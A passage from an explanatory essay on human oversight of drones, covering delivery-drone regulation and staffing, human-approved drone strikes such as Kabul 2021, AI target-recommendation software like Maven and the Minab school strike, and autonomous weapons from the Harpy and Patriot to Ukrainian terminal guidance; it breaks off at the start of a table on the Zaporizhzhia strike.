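The crash of a much larger military drone shows how the switch from human control to a safe default can go wrong. According to Marchbank, the ground workstation for an RQ-4B Global Hawk, an American surveillance aircraft, locked up 14 hours into a flight on 6 August 2021. Engineers had programmed the aircraft to return to base by itself in such a case. But the remote pilot did not cut the ground link, which left the aircraft too high. It tried to abandon the landing, missed the runway and crashed 6.8 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota.

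The Air Force investigators found that if the pilot had cut the link, the aircraft would have descended as its published procedures required and approached the runway normally. Someone had foreseen the failure and written a suitable procedure, but a person still had to start it. A rule such as "If the link is lost, go home" also needs a definition of "lost". In this case the pilot's workstation had stopped responding while the link to the aircraft remained open.

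A delivery company could reduce this risk by having the supervisor's workstation send a signal every few seconds that its controls are working, and programming the drone to fly home if the signal stops. The supervisor would then have one less decision to make. This would not help if the workstation kept sending the signal while showing an old picture, so engineers would have to think of that case separately.

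The pilot's mistake also fits a more general weakness. Hobbs says people monitor automation poorly when they have little to do, and an emergency may startle them after hours of monotony. Better automation makes these monotonous periods longer. It may therefore be safer to ask a supervisor specific questions than to have her watch 30 normal flights for a rare fault, provided that the software can detect when her answer is needed.

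### From a pilot to a company

Small commercial drones in the United States already fly under rules called Part 107. The FAA finalised these in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds and amended them in 2021 to allow some flights over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. Under Part 107, a remote pilot is personally responsible for the flight, even when working for a company (DroneLife, 2025). The rules are written for flights in which the pilot can see the drone. A company that wants to fly a drone out of the pilot's sight needs a waiver or exemption, and Pilot Institute describes a pipeline operator that has to manage 20 waivers.

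Part 108 would move the responsibility to the company. For the larger operations that need an operating certificate, it would also divide the pilot's job between two positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. A flight coordinator would oversee the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate from the FAA. Pilot Institute says coordinators would instead need at least five hours' supervised experience with the model of drone they oversee, and could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

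The proposal sets no single limit on the number of drones per coordinator. Nilsson cites a clause that forbids companies from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than she can safely manage, in emergencies as well as normal conditions. The manufacturer would have to publish a ratio of drones to coordinators for each model, and the FAA would assess plans to fly several drones case by case.

The limit of 100 delivery drones in Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS* applies to the fleet of a company with a permit, the simpler authorisation for lower-risk work. A company that wanted a larger fleet would need an operating certificate, which involves closer scrutiny.

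Even a modest ratio of drones to coordinators would greatly reduce staffing. Suppose a company keeps 100 drones in the air for 12 hours a day, seven days a week. With one person per drone, it would need 8,400 hours of work a week, or 168 people working the maximum of 50 hours. If each coordinator could oversee 30 drones, four on duty at a time would be enough, and seven people could cover the week.

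Part 108 was still not final in early December 2026. The FAA sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, and Congress had set a 7 December deadline for publishing it. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that nobody outside the government had yet seen the text. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said in July that the final rule would be very close to the published proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The right-of-way rules may be the most likely to change, since the FAA asked for further comments on them.

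### Europe's missing supervisor

European law still relies on the idea of a remote pilot, which becomes awkward as drones need less piloting. In *Towards regulating human oversight*, Nawaz (2025) examines three European Union regulations on the operation, design and traffic management of civil drones and identifies three weaknesses in their provisions for human oversight: the definition of "remote pilot" is problematic, the treatment of fully autonomous flights is paradoxical, and the design requirements are inadequate.

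EU law defines a remote pilot as a person who either works the controls or monitors an automatic flight and remains able to change its course at any time. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Together, these definitions suggest a paradox, because the remote pilot of an autonomous flight lacks an ability that the first definition requires. A company may then find it hard to tell whom the law holds responsible for watching the flight, or what that person should be able to do.

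The gap in the design rules may matter more in practice, because a person legally required to supervise a drone can do so only if the manufacturer has given her suitable information and controls. Nawaz recommends that the EU reconsider the different human roles and its "operation-centric" approach, under which a company's duties depend largely on the kind of flight it plans.

The American proposal already partly redefines the roles, since a coordinator doesn't have to be a pilot in the traditional sense. But it has a similar tension, because the coordinator must intervene to keep conditions safe, yet may have only a few simple commands, and the link may fail. DroneUp calls the new job title ambiguous and wants to keep the remote pilot role, arguing that established roles have made it clear for decades who is accountable. The company has a point about accountability, but a familiar title would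 not give the person more control over the aircraft.

### What a supervisor costs per delivery

To see how much a company gains from assigning more drones to each supervisor, suppose a supervisor costs $30 an hour and each drone makes three deliveries an hour. If she oversees N drones, her cost per delivery is $30/(3N). Suppose everything else, including the drone, its battery, maintenance and loading, costs $5 per delivery. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any company.

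| Drones per supervisor | Deliveries an hour | Supervisor's cost per delivery | Total cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| 10 | 30 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| 30 | 90 | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| 100 | 300 | $0.10 | $5.10 |

Increasing the number of drones per supervisor from one to ten saves $9 per delivery, and increasing it to 30 saves another 67 cents. Removing the supervisor would then save only 33 cents, or about 6 per cent of the total cost. Beyond 40 drones, she costs less than 25 cents per delivery, so the company would save more by cutting its other costs by 5 per cent than by eliminating her job.

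The company pays the supervisor by the hour, so her cost per delivery rises when there are few orders. If 30 drones make only one delivery each in an hour, it reaches $1. Having enough customers can therefore matter as much as better software. Bad weather also limits the ratio of drones to supervisors, because it may cause many drones to need help at once, as happened to the driverless taxis during San Francisco's power cut.

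The supervisor can also pay for herself by rescuing deliveries that the software would abandon. Suppose the software flags 5 per cent of drop sites as uncertain, which with 30 drones means four or five cases an hour. If a failed delivery costs $10 in refunds and wasted flying, she covers her wage by safely completing three of them an hour. The company then keeps her because abandoning deliveries costs money, even though nobody would be hurt without her. This reason disappears once the software can resolve most of these cases by itself.

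Preventing accidents is a separate reason to employ a supervisor, but it is harder to evaluate. She costs 33 cents per delivery, so she pays for herself if she prevents one accident with $1 million of harm in every three million deliveries. If her 30 drones make 90 deliveries an hour in total, that is one accident in about 33,000 hours of work. Few companies could tell from their own records whether she achieves this. Since removing her would save so little, a cautious company might reasonably keep her without knowing.

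### What the technology needs and what the law adds

A drone has to be able to finish its flight safely without help, because any radio link can fail and leave even an attentive supervisor unable to intervene. With that ability, it doesn't need someone to watch every minute of every flight. A delivery company still needs people to choose the operating area, write the procedures, load parcels, repair aircraft and fetch those that land in the wrong place. It may also need someone to respond when drones request guidance during flight, depending mainly on how many abandoned deliveries it will tolerate.

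Staffing also depends heavily on the law. Flights under Part 107 commonly have one person for each drone. AVweb's *Part 108’s Implications for Drone and GA Safety* contrasts this model with the proposed Part 108's emphasis on the organisation. If Part 108 takes effect as proposed, a company could assign the same aircraft, running the same software, to a coordinator who has no pilot's certificate and also oversees other drones. Any resulting reduction in staff would be due to the change in the law. However, the law depends partly on the technology, since manufacturers would need evidence for the ratios of drones to coordinators that they publish.

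Regulation can also keep people from doing a task they are able to do. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators complained that Part 108 would effectively rule out flying by hand, because coordinators would give high-level commands to automated systems. The FAA observes, in a part of the proposal quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), that the industry has come to rely on technology for safety, partly because a drone has nobody on board who could take control. A reasonable argument for the restriction is that a person who takes over with a delayed and incomplete picture may make things worse. Operators who have flown safely by hand for years may still resent losing an option they would want in an unusual emergency.

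The proposal is strictest where a crash could hurt the most people. In the most sparsely populated of its five categories, drones would mainly have to keep 50 feet away from people not involved in the flight. The fourth category would require an operating certificate. In the fifth, which Pilot Institute describes as within half a mile of a group of 2,500 or more, drones would also have to detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast their position. As the risk to people rises, the FAA would mainly require better sensors and closer scrutiny of the company, but it would not require a pilot at the controls of each drone.

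## Drone strikes decided by people

A delivery drone that can't interpret a shape on a lawn can fly home with the parcel. An armed drone can also hold its fire, and it can often circle for hours while people try to find out more. They can do this from another continent if the satellite link works. Holder, Minor and Mair observe in *Targeting Legality* (2018) that armed drones take more people to operate than conventional military aircraft.

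### Who takes part

The pilot and the sensor operator sit together in a ground station. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon, while the sensor operator aims the camera and keeps a laser on the target to guide the missile. Analysts, often at another base, watch the same video and compare it with intercepted calls and other intelligence. A legal adviser tells the commander whether a strike would be lawful, and the commander decides whether to order it. In Britain, a policy adviser also considers whether a strike that the lawyer judges lawful should go ahead, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

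The crew therefore depends on other people for much of what it knows about the target. It can still call off an attack if a child walks into view, and a sensor operator can sometimes steer a missile away in its last seconds. Holder and her colleagues note that drones are attractive partly because so many people can scrutinise a strike, but argue that this also spreads responsibility thinly. Information can also change as it passes between people. If an analyst writes "possible weapon" and a colleague reports a weapon, the commander may act as though the weapon were confirmed when nobody was sure of it.

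### The three legal tests

The law of war sets three tests for an attack. Their best-known wording is in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the addition, but it accepts the basic principles.

The first test, distinction, allows an attacker to aim at enemy fighters and military objects, but not at civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and then only while they do so. A better camera may show whether a man is carrying a rifle, but it can remain unclear whether he is taking a direct part even when everybody agrees on what he did. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counted planting a homemade bomb as direct participation, but not assembling one in a workshop. Some military lawyers consider this definition too narrow.

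The facts can also remain in doubt long after a strike. Holder and colleagues cite figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which tracked American drone strikes in Pakistan, Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia. By April 2018 it had counted at least 4,788 strikes since 2004, which had killed between 7,497 and 10,858 people, including between 738 and 1,569 civilians. The higher estimate of civilian deaths is more than twice the lower one, so the record is a poor source of examples for training a machine, and it is hard to calculate how often people get the decision wrong.

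The second test, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Engineers can estimate how far a blast will reach, and analysts can count the people within that distance. But the law doesn't say how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a rocket launcher. Armed forces have partly formalised the decision by requiring a more senior officer's approval when the expected number of deaths exceeds a set limit. That officer must still judge whether the harm is excessive.

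The third test requires feasible precautions. Attackers must do what they can to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and stop if they discover a mistake. Much of this would fit on a checklist, including the age of the satellite pictures and whether a smaller weapon would do. But "feasible" still needs interpretation, because another hour of watching would often reveal something useful, and how long a commander should wait depends on how dangerous it is to wait.

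Software that follows written rules could do part of the work for each test, but it couldn't complete any of them in a difficult case. Passing all three tests may not be enough to justify a strike. An article in *War on the Rocks* describes a hypothetical lawful strike on a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Killing him might prevent further attacks but end the talks, and the article argues that no algorithm can resolve the choice.

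### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In August 2021, three days before an American drone strike in Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, where American forces were evacuating people. Intelligence reports warned of another attack. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how a strike cell in Qatar, a team responsible for finding and stopping such attacks, followed a car driven by Zemerai Ahmadi. The team thought he was a threat, but he worked for an American aid organisation.

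General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, explained the mistake in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Intelligence had suggested that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. Ahmadi drove a white Corolla and stopped at a place that analysts associated with the group. Drones followed him for about eight hours, and the team saw men load the car with what it took to be explosives. When he parked in a courtyard near the airport, the crew fired. A second, larger burst of flame seemed to confirm that the car had held a bomb, but investigators later thought a propane tank was the more likely cause.

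The strike hit the courtyard of Ahmadi's home. It killed three adults and seven children, according to Vergun's *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a review of the Kabul strike that included interviews with 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him attributing the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of law, but his full report is classified, so outsiders can't check how he reached that conclusion. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that one of the errors was failing to notice a child just before the strike.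 According to Said, the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but a viewer would have had to look hard to see the child.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak the signs may have been. Suppose one car in 100,000 in Kabul carried a bomb, one in 20 was a white Corolla, and the bomber certainly drove one. Seeing a white Corolla then raises the chance of a bomb to about one in 5,000. If one car in 100 stopped at a suspicious address, and the bomber certainly would, the chance rises to about one in 50. Seeing the driver load bags should raise it very little, because ordinary drivers often do the same. But an analyst who already believes the driver is an attacker may see the bags as explosives and count them as strong evidence. The team can then become more confident over eight hours of watching without learning much more about whether the driver is an attacker.

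The Kabul strike went wrong mainly because of factual errors. If Ahmadi had been driving a bomb to the airport, few lawyers would have doubted that he was taking part in hostilities. The team also misjudged proportionality because it had missed the children. Deciding whether to wait needed the most judgement, since a delay could have killed people at the airport if there had been a bomb.

Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as having someone challenge the team's interpretation. He also wanted teams to share information better and the military to review how it checks for civilians before a strike. These are largely changes to procedure, which suggests more written rules could have helped, though no rule would have identified Ahmadi. Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) objected that the American military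 had long failed to address problems with its procedures and intelligence analysis. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### A firefight in Afghanistan

Soldiers on the ground can make a similar mistake. In August 2009 Ray Ramos commanded a platoon of Rangers, elite American infantry, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that the platoon had been fighting for 20 hours when intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking them and getting closer. His snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

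All the information Ramos had supported the same conclusion. But the reports may not have been independent, since soldiers who expect an enemy to approach are more likely to interpret movement as the enemy. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify. But a child crouching in a ruined street could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer the child's intent from context, whereas AI only compares its inputs with statistical patterns. He doesn't expect more data or computing power to remove that limit.

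That last step is the weakest part of his argument. Soldiers also learn patterns from experience, and a machine might reach the right answer in a different way, as Susskind argued about chess. Ramos is more persuasive when he points out that war involves deliberate deception. An enemy who learns what the software looks for can change his behaviour, so a system that did well in last month's tests may fail this month. People can be deceived too, but they may notice that something has changed even if they weren't trained to spot that particular trick.

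His own story doesn't show that people judge better than machines. He thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the reports and flagged contradictions. In Kabul, too, people made the fatal decision after hours of observation. Still, a machine given the same intelligence and trained to treat the same signs as suspicious might have attacked Ahmadi sooner.

Two disasters don't show how often people fail. Investigators study a strike that kills a family, but they rarely hear of one that somebody called off after noticing signs of civilians, such as a bicycle in the yard. To compare people with machines fairly, we would need to count both the mistakes people make and the ones they prevent.

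### The case for letting machines decide

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, without claiming that they would be perfect. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can wait for better evidence before shooting. It doesn't become angry when a friend dies. Arkin also thought it could avoid the human habit of dismissing information that contradicts an expectation. He proposed software called an "ethical governor", which would check each planned attack against rules drawn from the law and block any attack that broke them.

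Remote control already provides part of what Arkin wanted, since the team in Qatar was in no danger from Ahmadi's car, though it feared for the people at the airport. Arkin's point about contradictory information applies more directly to Kabul. An ethical governor would have helped only if it had received the correct facts. If its input had been that the car held explosives and the courtyard was empty, none of its rules would have blocked the strike.

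The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. The events in Kabul and Ramos's firefight support him. In a reply to Heller, Marta Bo challenges the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people, and considers the comparison between humans and machines flawed. One difficulty with the comparison is that people choose the machine's data, its targets and where it operates, so its record partly reflects their judgement. Bo also disputes that mistakes in war will always leave a gap in accountability, with or without AI.

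A lack of emotion may be less of an advantage than Arkin suggests. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that there are moral limits to making violence systematic, and points out that colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide all involved systematic violence. Soldiers may shoot too soon out of fear, but they may also refuse an order to kill prisoners out of pity. A machine designed to follow its commander's instructions would protect those prisoners only if it had a rule against killing them that the commander could not remove.

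David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has moved towards Arkin's position. A commission he chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground combat to comply with the Geneva Conventions. It doubted that machines could distinguish civilians from combatants or assess proportionality. Omand writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that advances in AI have changed his mind. He now thinks it should be possible to train a machine to act ethically, though he considers this much harder in a crowded city than at sea.

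Omand lists the questions a person in the loop must answer, including whether the target is legitimate, how reliable the intelligence is, how many civilians might die and whether there is time to wait. He thinks a machine could make these trade-offs using weights set by commanders. The machine could record the weights, so investigators would know what the commander had valued, which they often can't find out when a person has decided in seconds under fire.

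Omand gives no formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Let p be the probability that the target is genuine, M the military value of hitting it, C the expected number of civilian deaths and w the weight given to each death. The machine attacks if

pM − wC > 0

Suppose p is 0.9, M is 10 and C is 2. The machine attacks if w is 3, because 9 − 6 = 3, but not if w is 5, because 9 − 10 = −1. The commander has in effect decided in advance what counts as excessive, and the machine applies that decision to cases the commander has never seen.

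The formula can also produce an unlawful attack. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a man is an important enemy commander, so p is 0.3, and M is 40. One bystander would die with him. C is 1.7, which is 1 for the bystander plus 0.7 for the chance that the man is a civilian. With w at 5, the result is 12 − 8.5 = 3.5, so the machine would kill a man who is more likely to be a civilian than a commander. The law doesn't allow a high military value to make up for that doubt. A programmer could add a minimum value for p, but somebody has to realise that the rule needs one.

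Omand would hold the commander who set the weights accountable. That makes responsibility clearer than it was in Kabul, where ten people died and nobody was disciplined. But a record of the weights would not have revealed the mistake in Kabul, because the team's error was in p, its confidence that the car was a threat. Investigators would also need to know how the machine arrived at p. *War on the Rocks* similarly argues that investigators could reconstruct what analysts in the Kabul case saw and assumed, and that armed forces cannot learn this way if nobody can follow a machine's reasoning.

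Omand expects machines to make fewer errors than people, but he offers no test results. Much of his argument is about speed, since a warship facing a swarm of drones may have only seconds to respond. He also sees no realistic prospect of a treaty banning autonomous weapons. He would therefore have people set the limits beforehand and let the machine decide when there is no time to ask them. These are reasons a person might be left out of the decision, but they aren't evidence that the machine would decide well.

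His change of mind also illustrates a danger in arguing that people must stay involved because machines are not yet good enough. A better machine can defeat that argument, though not the argument that a person should answer for each killing. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, warned against basing regulation on the state of technology.

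### Software that proposes targets

Software can suggest what to attack and wait for a commander's approval. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) recounts that Google, an early partner, withdrew after more than 3,000 employees protested, and that the data company Palantir took over. The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals to classify possible targets and recommend weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system uses Anthropic's language model, Claude, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

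The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Not all of these attacks were drone strikes, but they raise the same question about what a person's approval is worth.

Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, and that one person has now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, the 2003 planning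 would have taken 52 to 104 hours per target. One person working two 60-hour weeks on 2,000 targets would spend less than four minutes on each. Sankar has a product to sell, and other people may have examined the targets afterwards, so this is at best a rough measure of how much planning time has fallen.

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *War on the Rocks* calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be right for one commander who approved every strike as it came up, but many people can work at once, and they can examine a fixed target such as a barracks days before an attack. Fifty reviewers working two 12-hour days could give each of 1,000 targets 72 minutes.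 To judge the quality of approval, we would need to know how many people examined each target and for how long, which we can't work out from the number of strikes.

People catch fewer mistakes when they have less time to check each target. Suppose a human in the loop reviews 1,000 proposed targets, 20 of which are mistakes. If the reviewer spends an hour on each target and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, four mistaken strikes go ahead. If the reviewer spends a minute on each and catches 10 per cent, 18 go ahead.

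Even a slow check may not help if the reviewer has only the information the software used. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. No published investigation has established what part AI played. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

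Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as military. Satellite pictures show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017. An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. More time would not have helped a reviewer who relied on the database to discover the error.

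The officials also said that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These staff may therefore have been relying on a check that Palantir had never promised. Former military officials blamed people rather than AI for the strike, because people had supplied the old data. They may be right about the cause, but a system that lets people act on old data faster also leaves less time to discover the mistake.

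The missing check didn't require much judgement. Software can compare the date of a record with recent pictures and flag a building that has changed. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies and for reasons to reject a target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. People needed to know that there was a school beside the naval base before they could decide what to do about it, and that decision would still have been theirs.

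The Pentagon had also cut the staff of its teams responsible for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have prevented the strike.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not met its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that its failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though its report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. A legal duty to verify targets evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone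 has the time or information to do it.

### Making approval worth more

*War on the Rocks* identifies two further problems with approval. People often defer to sophisticated systems, a tendency researchers call automation bias. And a commander who sees only the options that software has selected can reject a bad one but may never learn of a better one. The article suggests using AI to challenge each proposed target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, much as Said wanted a person to challenge the strike team's interpretation. This could make a minute of human attention more useful. But if the second system relies on the same outdated database as the first, it may miss the same errors.

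The evidence that targeting software reduces civilian harm is weak, though its supporters hope it will do so by giving commanders better information. *Military Times* puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, though people and other data can correct an error before it becomes a proposed target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but that doesn't prove the software was to blame, since the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

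Better accuracy may not reduce the number of mistakes if it also encourages more strikes. If software halves the error rate but the number of strikes rises tenfold, mistaken strikes rise fivefold. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

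An armed force could measure how well the staff who approve its targets catch mistakes. Airports test their screeners by inserting false images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags. A military command could add targets it knows to be wrong to the list awaiting approval and count how many its staff reject. It would need a safeguard to prevent any attack on those targets. If the staff approved most of the planted targets, they would probably be missing many real mistakes too.

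## Drones that select their own targets

A commander with a minute to approve a target can still reject it, but an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People decide to launch it, but they don't pick the particular object it hits. Such weapons are older than today's machine learning, and the early ones followed rules simple enough for an engineer to write down.

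### A rule for attacking radars

Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. It can detect and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

A radar is an unusually easy target to define. It has to transmit to work, which gives away its position, and engineers can measure the frequency and rhythm of its pulses. The rule can be roughly "attack any signal on this list that comes from inside this area". It doesn't need a general definition of a military target, because civilians rarely own anything that transmits like an anti-aircraft battery. Consulting a person about each radar may mean losing the target, because a crew that fears an attack can switch its radar off during the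 delay.

The rule doesn't account for a school beside the radar or a crew that is trying to surrender, because a receiver that picks up radar signals can't detect either. The people who launch the weapon have to allow for such risks in advance by choosing where and when it may search.

### When an exact rule was wrong

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

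A British board of inquiry explained the first incident in a report that the Ministry of Defence published in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, because of how the jet was flying and because the jet's identification equipment, which had probably failed, didn't reply. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery's crew thought a missile was coming for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

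The computer had applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad, which shows that a decision can be formalised exactly and still be wrong. Keeping a human in the loop didn't help much, because the crew had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so the Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million could produce several incidents. The board recommended giving operators more oversight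 and control. A Harpy over enemy territory can use a crude rule more safely, since there should be few friendly radars for it to find.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

A person chooses the target for most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine. The pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. When she finds an armoured vehicle, she marks it on her screen, and software on the drone tracks it from frame to frame. If jamming (radio noise that drowns out the pilot's signal) cuts the link, the software keeps tracking the target and completes the attack. This is terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. The weapons expert Amy McAuliffe describes in Salon how a Ukrainian drone hit what was probably a Russian tank this way in November 2025.

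The link is especially likely to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone descends and hills or buildings block the signal. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that one Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance, which steers the drone during this last stage, and target locking as tasks for which machine learning is easier to put on drones, because they are predictable and specific and need little computing power.

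Terminal guidance automates the flying, but the pilot still has to judge what the object is, whose it is and whether to attack it. The software only has to work out which part of the next picture shows the vehicle the pilot chose. That question has a correct answer, and engineers can test the software against thousands of hours of video.

A drone that continues its attack after the link has failed takes away the pilot's chance to change her mind. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target after the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack. The pilot is in the loop only when she chooses the target. The crews of large American drones can sometimes call off an attack until the missile's last seconds of flight.

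### What the ministry and the manufacturer claim

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claimed in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that Ukrainian forces were making ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as in January. It also said that a human still decides whether to strike. It did not give the January figure or the number of failed attacks, so the rise could come from using more guided drones rather than better ones.

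The ministry had just tested products from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the vehicle in two out of three attempts, and six companies passed.

This standard isn't very demanding. If a drone hits its target with probability p, it passes with probability

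3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits half the time would therefore pass the test half the time, and one that hits nine times in ten would pass about 97 per cent of the time. The test also measured whether a drone could hit the right vehicle, but not whether it could avoid switching to a similar one driving alongside. Such a test may be good enough for an army that wants to buy quickly and can replace a bad product.

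The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company that makes the TFL-1, claims that its module raises hit rates two to five times. The module costs from $150 and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) gave the same range. These are the company's own figures. When the drone maker Vyriy adopted the module, Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. A fivefold rise is possible only if at most about one drone in five hits its target without the module, which is plausible under heavy jamming but not in general. RBC-Ukraine reports that all of the first ten launches hit in an early trial. A system with a 74 per cent hit rate would do that in about one in 20 such trials.

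If the claims are roughly right, the module makes each hit much cheaper. A $400 drone that hits one time in five costs $2,000 per hit. If the module adds $80 and doubles the hit rate, that falls to $1,200. DroneXL (2026) made the same calculation from the company's figures and found that the cost of a successful strike would fall by roughly 40 to 70 per cent.

The price claims aren't quite consistent. Vyriy's drone with the module cost about $448 in September 2025. If $150 of that was for the module, the module added about 50 per cent to the drone's price, not the 10 or 20 per cent claimed. Even then, doubling the hit rate would make each hit 25 per cent cheaper, so an army could want terminal guidance on all its drones without believing the most optimistic figures.

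### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation based on the findings of Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They concluded that people had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software had then chosen what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, lists the evidence they found in the wreckage of this and other Molniya drones.

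| What investigators found | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
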